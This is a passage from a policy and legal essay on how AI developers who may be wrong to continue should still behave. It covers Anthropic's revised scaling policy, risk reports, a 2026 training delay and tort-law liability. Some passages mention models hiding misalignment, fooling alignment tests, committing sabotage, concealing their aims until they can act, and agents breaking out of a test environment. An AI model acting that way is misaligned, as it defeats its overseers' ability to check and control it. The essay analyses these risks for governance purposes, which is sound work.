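The seventh principle is not to give power to unaccountable people or structures. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilárd, who had helped to start the atomic bomb project, organised a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb. The petition never reached Truman. Saunders concludes that people who create a dangerous technology can lose all say over how others use it.

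He thought OpenAI fell short here. He credited the company with agreeing not to release systems above a certain level of danger unless it could reduce the risk, but its chief executive could still overrule the internal safety advisers. OpenAI also made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose millions of dollars in shares if they criticised the company, though it later took steps to undo this under pressure. Such agreements violate several conduct norms because they silence the people best placed to warn the public and regulators.

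Saunders criticised Anthropic over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to advise the attorney general on dangerous models. Anthropic successfully argued for removing the division, saying that its mandate was too vague and that it might harm smaller developers and innovation. Saunders replied that the division could not have imposed fines, and that a responsible company would have proposed a better design or lower penalties. He acknowledged that Anthropic later found the amended bill workable. His criticism suggests that a practical way to tell honest objection from obstruction is to check whether the company offers another way to give outsiders the same oversight.

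The last principle is to notice when you can't uphold the others. Warning signs include bad decisions that nobody corrects and managers who withhold important information. Saunders thinks the safest default is to leave. But he later added that much depends on what else a person could do, and that he would not blame someone who saw a wrong but had no real way to act on it.

Most safety researchers who stay to improve the safeguards have a weaker case for staying than a soldier McMahan describes, who remains in an unjust army to direct its attacks towards less important targets. McMahan counts this soldier as, in effect, fighting for the other side. The soldier makes his army less likely to win, whereas a researcher who makes a model safe enough to sell also helps the company build the next one.

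## Company rules for going ahead when risk is high

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out what the company must do in the situation its critics describe, where it believes the industry's absolute risk is high but wants to continue anyway. Anthropic wrote these rules for itself and has changed them considerably since first publishing them in September 2023.

### From a limit on risk to a plan

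GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy defined levels of capability, listed the safeguards each level would need, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This commitment limited the company's absolute risk, regardless of what competitors did.

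Anthropic dropped the limit in February 2026. It reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that total risk is what matters to society, and that this depends on several developers. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while the others went on without any, the least careful firms would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

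Anthropic therefore separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarises both as they appear in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
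| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels |
| Sabotage important work, if they had the wrong goals | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
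| Automate research, or speed it up dramatically | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment and safeguards, and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for basic weapons and sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. It states no such expectation for new weapons or automated research. The gap between its plan and its recommendations is therefore widest for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promises to promote the recommendations by example, research and lobbying, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

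Parts of the plan are also weaker than commitments. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and other work, and the company says it will grade itself against them. It also says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. The old policy required a pause under certain conditions, whereas this wording leaves the decision to the company.

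### Going ahead because others would

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards for each kind of catastrophe it tracks, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks it has found. Anthropic has further rules for cases where it finds that absolute risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is small.

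1. It must admit the absolute risk. This applies to every Risk Report: if a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, Anthropic must acknowledge it, even if other developers' models mean that its own adds relatively little.
2. It must analyse its competitors by describing how its current and future models and safeguards compare with theirs, and how the comparison affected its assessment.
3. It must state the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones, including any benefit to safety research and policy.
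4. It must report its advocacy, meaning what it did to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.
5. It must get approval from higher up. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

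Several of these rules suit a developer that isn't going to stop. A company that defends its work by saying it adds little risk will be tempted to mention only that marginal risk, and the duty to admit absolute risk counters that temptation. The report on advocacy helps outsiders check the company's claim that it would slow down if its rivals did.

However, none of the steps sets a maximum level of risk. The board and the Trust could approve a report whether it estimated the industry's risk at 1% or 30%. Anthropic must describe its advocacy, but it could comply by describing very little. Every frontier developer could follow this procedure faithfully and still go ahead.

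Anthropic also decides whether the extra steps apply. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, finds that two of the document's four risk ratings had worsened since the previous report, but neither was above "low". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. A company that gives itself ratings like these can defend its work without mentioning competitors, and then it doesn't need to analyze their safeguards or hold the board vote.

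Low risk ratings depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. It gives four grounds, including the company's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent the four are. If a model could fool the tests for the same reason that earlier models had seemed safe, the four grounds together would be little stronger than one. Anthropic also claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Its case therefore relies more on the models being trustworthy than on its ability to contain an untrustworthy one.

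### A policy for a developer that thinks it is justified

Anthropic does not concede anywhere in its policy that going ahead might be wrong. It says it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models outweigh the harms for the world as a whole, which is a proportionality test that it applies to its own work. Critics can reject its verdict that the benefits justify the risks and still want it to publish its estimates and compare itself with its rivals.

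Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, connects how a developer should act with whether it may proceed more closely than the separation view does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls wondering early in his career whether to work on AI. He decided that the risk depends on how people build the technology, and he thinks the right choices can make it "very small". He treats good safeguards as part of the reason a developer may proceed, whereas on the separation view a developer should take them whether or not it may proceed.

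In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Zvi agrees that carelessness makes AI more dangerous and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This stopping condition is weak because it depends on the company changing its mind and Amodei attaches no test result or date to it.

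### Promises that depend on competitors

All that remains of Anthropic's old promise to pause is some commitments to delay its work, which are in an appendix on competitors. Two of the appendix's three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
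| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Its own highly capable models will match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it has caught up |
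| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt for the same effort or less | It will make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard | Not necessarily |

The appendix has no row for a close competitor with poor safeguards, although Anthropic gave that case as its reason for rewriting the policy. If that case arises, Anthropic must still carry out its own plan, but it has not promised to delay.

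The commitments also don't bind Anthropic when it is uncertain, because they apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about other firms. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. This will be common because companies keep their unreleased models and their security secret. A stricter rule would require Anthropic to delay unless it had strong evidence that a careless rival was close behind.

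Even when Anthropic is ahead, its promise to delay lasts only as long as it considers its lead significant. Suppose the company is four months ahead and needs ten months to show that its next model is safe. After perhaps three months, it may no longer consider its lead significant. The promise would then lapse with seven months of safety work left, although the model would be no safer than when the delay began.

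If five companies all made the promise in the second row and all had strong safeguards, each would be bound to keep up with the others. If one of them had weak safeguards, the other four would not be bound to delay, and if all five had weak safeguards, the promise would require nothing of anyone. Such promises can help preserve a good standard that every company has already reached, but they don't require any company to go first.

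### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

These details began to matter in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, nine days before it went public, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met its threshold for automated research.

The policy gives two ways to meet it. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, with even faster progress likely to follow. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, AI effectively scales up by a factor of nine, so a company that doubled the rate would scale up by a factor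 of 81 (nine times nine) in one year.

Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. He also sees a good reason to take expectations into account, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind that progress is over and any safety decision based on the benchmark comes too late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not reveal which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

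If Anthropic crosses the threshold by deciding that AI is about to accelerate AI research dramatically, it is committed to the measures in its own plan, which are mainly better records, more research and more reports. They include comprehensive logs of its AI development, which it wants to search for signs of misconduct by its staff and its models. The policy once promised pauses, but crossing the threshold now probably does not commit the company to any delay. It would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was about to build a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors had contained the risk. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead is hard to find.

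Anthropic had also redefined the threshold twice since February. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress was constant or slowing. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been hard to define. A rule is less reassuring if the developer it binds can keep redefining when it applies, though Anthropic's reasons are plausible and it later declared the threshold met.

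### Was the rewrite a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which Calvin had criticised over a draft bill it shared with Congress. One complaint is that the February rewrite abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Another is that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, which he says has no binding provisions on how it uses its models internally.

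Amodei answered with his own list, including Anthropic's strict filters against biological weapons, its support for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its delay in releasing a model called Mythos. Zvi accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost and is glad that Amodei replied at length. He concludes that even the best available company may not be good enough.

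Amodei's list shows that the company has sometimes acted on its principles, but it doesn't answer the charge about the promise. Anthropic did reserve the right to change its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes them. On a strict reading, Anthropic withdrew its promise before the promise required it to pause.

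That reading is unlikely to reassure anyone who relied on the promise. A commitment to pause is mainly useful when pausing would set a company back and rivals are close. Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the commitment in 2023, so it had every reason to expect that situation. If having competitors is a good reason to withdraw the promise, it was also a good reason not to make it. The people who heard the promise, including staff deciding where to work, could reasonably complain that they learned its real terms only later.

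The company's defence is stronger on what it should do now than on what it did to those people. If a lone pause really would leave the least careful firms to set the pace, keeping the promise would increase the danger to the public, whom it was meant to protect. But this depends on the same disputed claims about rivals as the rest of the developers' case, and Amodei himself acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

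The rewrite also replaced the promise to keep risk below a limit with something of value, mainly a promise to tell people about the risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of the Risk Reports at first. Anthropic used them to disclose a good deal that it could have kept to itself, some of it alarming. Both promises are useful conduct norms, but disclosure protects the public only if somebody acts on it. GovAI gives some reason to think that voluntary frameworks can lead to action, since lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

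### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of the kind that the policy no longer requires. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI had paused earlier in the year after its agents broke out of a test environment.

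Anthropic made other sacrifices for safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

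techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the training delay had taken place. Nobody outside had seen the original November date, nobody will see the day training starts, and the company alone judges when its safeguards are ready. The announcement wasn't new either. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. The commentator believes that something did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also observes that products kept appearing on schedule, including two new models on 9 November, and that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement. He warns against reading much into the rise, since index funds had to buy the stock that day.

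Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors, which makes it fairly credible but doesn't show whether six weeks was enough. The delay was considerable for a company in a race. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up about half of its lead. But the delay may have been very short compared with the time needed to reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks it would probably also take an international agreement.

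Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate such an agreement. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. This fallback is also a rule of conduct, but he would apply it only after a serious attempt to stop had failed. Amodei starts with rules for continuing because he thinks stopping is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

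The delay also weakens part of the argument for the February rewrite. Anthropic said then that it couldn't commit to acting alone, yet nine months later it did act alone and remained one of the leading companies. This suggests that it could have promised a limited delay, such as six weeks before each new generation of models, instead of none. It doesn't prove that the company could survive a pause of several years.

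A smaller rule from the same essay does take that form. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. As in the policy, the company's own plan differs from what it recommends for the industry, but here the company has at least committed to a definite minimum. The rule exempts work on alignment and security, and the commentator's main worry is that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could improve safety and also make the model more capable.

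### Who checks

The policy has outside reviewers read a Risk Report before the company redacts it for the public. Anthropic must use at least one reviewer when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice. They may publish anything their confidentiality duties allow, including criticism of Anthropic.

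The reviewers' main weakness is that they can comment but can't block a decision. They get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to publish their comments, so Anthropic may have made its decision before anyone reads them. The company hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but doesn't yet require it.

Anthropic argued in February that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, but METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic then said in its August report that AI was speeding up progress "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR reviewed this report and calculated from figures in the private version that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's statement was true, but it gave readers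 little idea of how close the company was to its threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

METR could see this only because it had the private version, and it couldn't share everything it saw. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models because, it said, they might help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it means the public can't examine the forecasts that Anthropic based its November decision on.

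Amodei proposed closer supervision in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, and restates its three steps in the sequel. First, companies should give embedded evaluators, who are outsiders, access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and the industry should together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei reports that it has begun working with such evaluators. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps for the whole industry.

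Someone working inside the company can notice a skipped test in the week it happens, whereas the reader of a Risk Report may learn of it months later. Embedded evaluators could also check claims that outsiders currently have to trust, such as when training starts. Mathur reports that Amodei wants the law to let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Until such a law exists, the company decides whether to halt, whatever the evaluators find.

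### How well Anthropic has kept its own rules

Anthropic reviewed its compliance after the policy's first year and reported four shortfalls on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had replaced the tests the policy named for models' ability to act on their own. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one field, the tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal in every case.

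These lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. The remedies are more troubling, because a company that can change its rules after breaking them will eventually have rules that describe what it already does. In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded at least partly by changing the rule. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the wording about tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. Some of this was sensible, since nobody could reliably measure the margin.

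In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more serious failure, as ai.rud.is notes. There had been an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block dangerous requests. The gap affected its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic presents the part of its policy that covers these filters as well established and expects to meet it continuously. If it can miss a fault there for eleven months, its confidence about harder problems, such as hidden misalignment, deserves somewhat less trust. However, the public knows about the gap because the company reported it.

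Anthropic has also met some of its goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its filters against biological weapons, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself, so the achievement is evidence of effort more than independent confirmation that the filters are good enough.

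The policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The reviewer can establish whether Anthropic published its report on time and obtained the right signatures, but not whether the signatories accepted too much risk. Anthropic's protections for staff partly make up for this. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public, as OpenAI's agreements might once have done. Anthropic must also show each Risk Report in full to at least 200 employees. Until July, the policy gave all staff with regular clearance the right to see it, but as the company grew, it decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

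## How law regulates activity it does not approve

Anthropic wrote its own policy and can change it, whereas law can bind a company against its will. Law has also long regulated conduct it does not approve of. A driver who has lost his licence should not be on the road, but if he hits a cyclist he must stop, as a licensed driver must.

Law can also make anyone who causes harm pay for it, hold people to a standard of care, or require tests and reports. All of these can leave open whether the activity should be permitted, though some versions implicitly settle that question.

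### Paying for harm without fault

Under the law of negligence, people must pay for injuries they cause only if they were careless. Strict liability makes them pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which, according to Open Casebook, are likely to injure people even when done with appropriate care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of someone struck by rubble from dynamite blasting nearby. He sees frontier AI development as a parallel case.

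Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide whether an activity should be allowed. If an AI model broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the hospital would have to prove that the developer's model did the damage, but not that the developer should have run the test differently or stayed out of frontier AI development. The developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its race with China justified the risk.

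The best-known case on paying for harm caused without fault is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds finished unloading at a dock in Duluth during a storm, with winds at 50 miles an hour and rising. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it frayed or broke, while the waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court found that leaving would have been highly imprudent and that the crew had shown good judgement. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The court added that the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and driven it into the dock.

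Two judges dissented, reasoning that the damage was an unavoidable accident and that anyone who builds a dock and does business with ships accepts the risk of storms. This is a reasonable point about a dock owner and his customer, who could have allowed for storms in their contract, but it doesn't apply to people who have never dealt with an AI company.

Developers often say that competition leaves them no responsible alternative to continuing. *Vincent* suggests that even if this is true, it doesn't settle who should bear the losses, because the ship's master had no responsible alternative either and his employer still had to pay.

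The ruling is puzzling if a duty to repair harm can come only from having done wrong. Steel (2025), in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, largely accepts the legal scholar Gregory Keating's reply that it would be unfair for the shipowner to benefit from the damage and leave the dock owner with the cost. Keating (2017), in *Is There Really No Liability Without Fault?*, holds that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, can treat an injury as justifiable and the failure to repair it as unjustifiable. Steel adds that without compensation, the dock owner would have sacrificed far more for someone else's property than people normally owe one another.

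Steel also finds strict liability easier to defend when people freely choose an activity they know will sometimes cause harm. An AI company that publishes estimates of the harm its models might do can hardly blame bad luck when that harm occurs.

*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) bases liability on how much risk the parties impose on each other. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but a company that uses dynamite endangers neighbours who pose no comparable danger to it. By this test, the public has a strong claim against an AI developer, while a rival developer has a weaker one because it imposes similar risks itself.

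### Conditional fault

Courts usually apply strict liability to activities they are content to let continue. They make a quarry pay for the windows it breaks, but they don't order it to stop blasting. In 1959 the legal scholar Robert Keeton wrote about conditional fault, where an activity is acceptable only if whoever carries it out compensates those it harms. Simons (1992), in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, develops the idea by asking how society would rank not acting, acting and paying for any harm, and acting without paying.

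| Kind of conduct | Example | How the options rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone drives negligently | Not doing it is best, doing it and paying is worse, and doing it without paying is worst |
| Justified by an emergency | A diabetic takes a stranger's insulin | Taking it and paying is at least as good as not taking it; if he can't pay, taking it may still be better than going without |
| Conditional fault | A company sets off fireworks | Operating and paying is at least as good as not operating; if it can't pay, it should not operate |

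An unjustified developer is at fault in Simons's sense, because by assumption it would do better to stop than to continue and pay for the damage. Simons holds that the main duty of such a developer is to avoid the faulty conduct, and that compensation is only a second-best response once the harm has happened. The duty to compensate is therefore secondary to the duty to stop, as is the duty to take safeguards. Simons also rejects the idea that damages are a price for permission to be negligent. The law against theft similarly doesn't permit people to steal if they accept prison.

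A victim may not notice any difference between these kinds of liability. The dock owner would have received $500 whether the ship's master had been prudent or reckless.

Simons's rough test for fault is whether we would want a court to forbid the conduct in advance, if that were practical. Critics of frontier AI would want a court to forbid its development even if the company could pay for all the damage it caused. If the conduct were only conditionally faulty, it would be enough to make the company prove in advance that it could pay, for example by buying insurance or posting a bond.

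Conditional fault therefore permits a company to proceed if it can pay. A law that licensed every adequately insured AI developer would do the same, and if the critics are right, that would be wrong however good the insurance. Critics could still support compulsory insurance as a rule of conduct for anyone who proceeds, but they would want the law to state that buying a policy doesn't authorise the work.

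### Weil's proposals for AI

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer article, identifies two gaps in American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for the victim's loss.

The first gap is serious for AI because a plaintiff who alleges negligence normally has to name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. If nobody knows how to solve a problem, there may be no such precaution. The plaintiff would then lose, even though the lack of a known precaution is one of the best reasons not to build the model. Strict liability removes this difficulty.

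According to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice for a talk Weil gave there, his proposed remedy combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

The punitive damages are meant for catastrophes. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. A company can't lose more than it owns, so for the shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion, a disaster that costs $10 trillion is no worse than one that costs $1 trillion. If everyone dies, nobody can sue or pay. Weil would therefore "pull forward" this liability by adding punitive damages to the compensation for smaller accidents, which the company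 would survive.

In an invented example, a weakness in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident. If a court added $10 billion in punitive damages to its award for the smaller accident, the company's expected cost from those damages would be $100 million, which is the right amount because it equals the expected loss from the disaster. A large AI company might be able to pay $10 billion.

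The calculation fails for extinction. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would amount to $80 quadrillion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $8 trillion, so the punitive damages for the smaller accident would have to be $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Some of the developers' own staff put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10, a thousand times higher. Punitive damages also depend on a smaller accident happening first, and a model that concealed its aims until it could act on them might never cause one.

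Weil acknowledges that liability could also lead companies to eliminate these warning accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. A developer might train its model not to commit small, visible break-ins but leave the underlying tendency in place. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. This restriction is sensible, but a court would have to determine which accidents share a cause with which catastrophes, and the researchers who study these models disagree about that.

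Weil is highly confident of his account of existing law but admits that his remedies are much more controversial. He says most objections come from people who doubt that AI poses catastrophic risks or that his plan is politically possible. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments bring in proper regulation. He argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost.

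His argument is good for harms that a company could pay for, such as hacked businesses. His opponents are closer to right about larger harms, because a rule against extinction has to take effect before the harm. Strict liability also lets the developer decide whether to proceed. Simons regards this as an advantage when the developer can judge better than a court whether its work is worth the damage. That reasoning fits the unjustified developer poorly, since by assumption it has already judged wrongly or doesn't care.

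### When nobody can pay

Conditional fault treats companies that can't pay more strictly than Weil's plan does. If a fireworks company should not operate when it can't cover the harm it might do, then an AI company should not operate when its models might do more damage than its assets and insurance could cover. No company can guarantee compensation for extinction, so a regulator who applied this condition literally would have to refuse permission to any developer that posed a real risk of causing extinction.

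A legislature would more likely require a fixed amount of insurance, and the amount could determine whether development could go ahead. The requirement would work as a fee if developers could easily afford the policy, but as a ban if no insurer would sell one, even if the legislature had never debated a ban.

Steel thinks a dock owner who knew a shipowner would be unable to pay could rightly turn the ship away if only replaceable property was at stake, but probably not if lives were in danger. The life of Simons's diabetic is in danger, and it may be better for him to take the insulin even if he can never pay for it.

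A developer that hopes to cure diseases differs from people who damage property to save lives, because it puts lives at risk, including those of the patients it hopes to cure, and sells the resulting product for profit. It might still claim the same exception. It might even claim to owe nothing, since Simons thinks that someone who burns down a house to stop a fire from destroying a city is not liable to the owner. The court in *Vincent*, however, remarked that the public must pay for property it takes out of necessity.

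Compensation is also limited when the victims die. Karhu points out in *Non-Compensable Harms* that a man who wrongfully breaks someone's finger owes the victim compensation, but if he had killed the victim, there would be no one left to compensate. He seems to owe less for the worse act. By this reasoning, a developer that caused extinction would owe no compensation at all.

Karhu's solution is that wrongdoers also have a duty to the world in general. To the extent that they can't compensate their victims, they must do a proportionate amount of good elsewhere. If a developer's model helped someone kill a thousand people, the developer would owe the bereaved families money and would also have to do good on a scale that matched the lost lives. It could not help strangers instead of compensating survivors, because Karhu thinks only compensation can discharge a debt to someone who can still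 receive it.

One objection is that this lets rich wrongdoers off lightly, since a donation of a few thousand pounds may save a life in a very poor country. Karhu blames the unequal distribution of wealth and notes that ordinary compensation is also easier for the rich. The reply is fair, but a wealthy AI company might still be tempted to treat such donations as a fee for endangering people. Karhu's view doesn't support that, because the duty comes from a wrong and doesn't make that wrong permissible. The duty also can't be fulfilled unless people survive to do the good and to benefit from it.

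Simons holds that the wrong lies in endangering people, so his theory allows for remedies before anyone dies. Those at risk could in principle claim compensation for the risk itself. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 0.1% chance of death would entitle each person to $10,000, or $80 trillion for everyone alive. No court will award this, but the sum gives some idea of how little of the risk developers now pay for. The other early remedy is an injunction, a court order that would directly enforce the duty to stop.

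### Can a court say how a burglar should behave?

To decide a negligence case, a court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. This comparison is awkward when a reasonable person would not have engaged in the activity at all.

Lord Asquith gave the standard example in the House of Lords' *National Coal Board v England* (1954). Two burglars agree to blow open a safe, and one handles the explosives so carelessly that he injures the other. Asquith thought the injured man "might find some difficulty" in suing. But if one burglar had picked the other's pocket on their way to the building and taken his watch, Asquith was sure the victim could sue over the theft, which he called "totally unconnected with the burglary".

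In *Pitts v Hunt*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1990, two teenagers who had been drinking set off home on a motorcycle. The 16-year-old rider had no licence or insurance, and his passenger encouraged him to ride recklessly and frighten people. They collided with a car, and the rider died. The injured passenger sued the rider's estate and lost. The three judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Balcombe held that the court could not set a standard of care between two people engaged in that kind of joint crime. English courts have treated illegality more flexibly since *Patel v Mirza* (2016), when the Supreme Court told them to weigh the purpose of the law that was broken and whether refusing the claim would be proportionate.

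Wrongdoers still owe a duty of care to everyone else. A neighbour injured by the explosion could have sued both burglars, and a pedestrian hit by the motorcycle could have sued the rider. The court could have compared the defendants with people who don't blow up safes or ride drunk, without having to decide how a careful burglar or a careful drunk rider would behave. The difficulty arises when someone who took part in the wrong asks the court to decide how his partner should have carried it out.

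Frontier AI development is legal, so these cases don't govern it directly, but they suggest who should be able to invoke a conduct norm against an unjustified developer. The people with the best claim are those the developer endangers who haven't joined its project. That includes almost everyone, even people who use a chatbot at work, because using it doesn't make them partners in building it.

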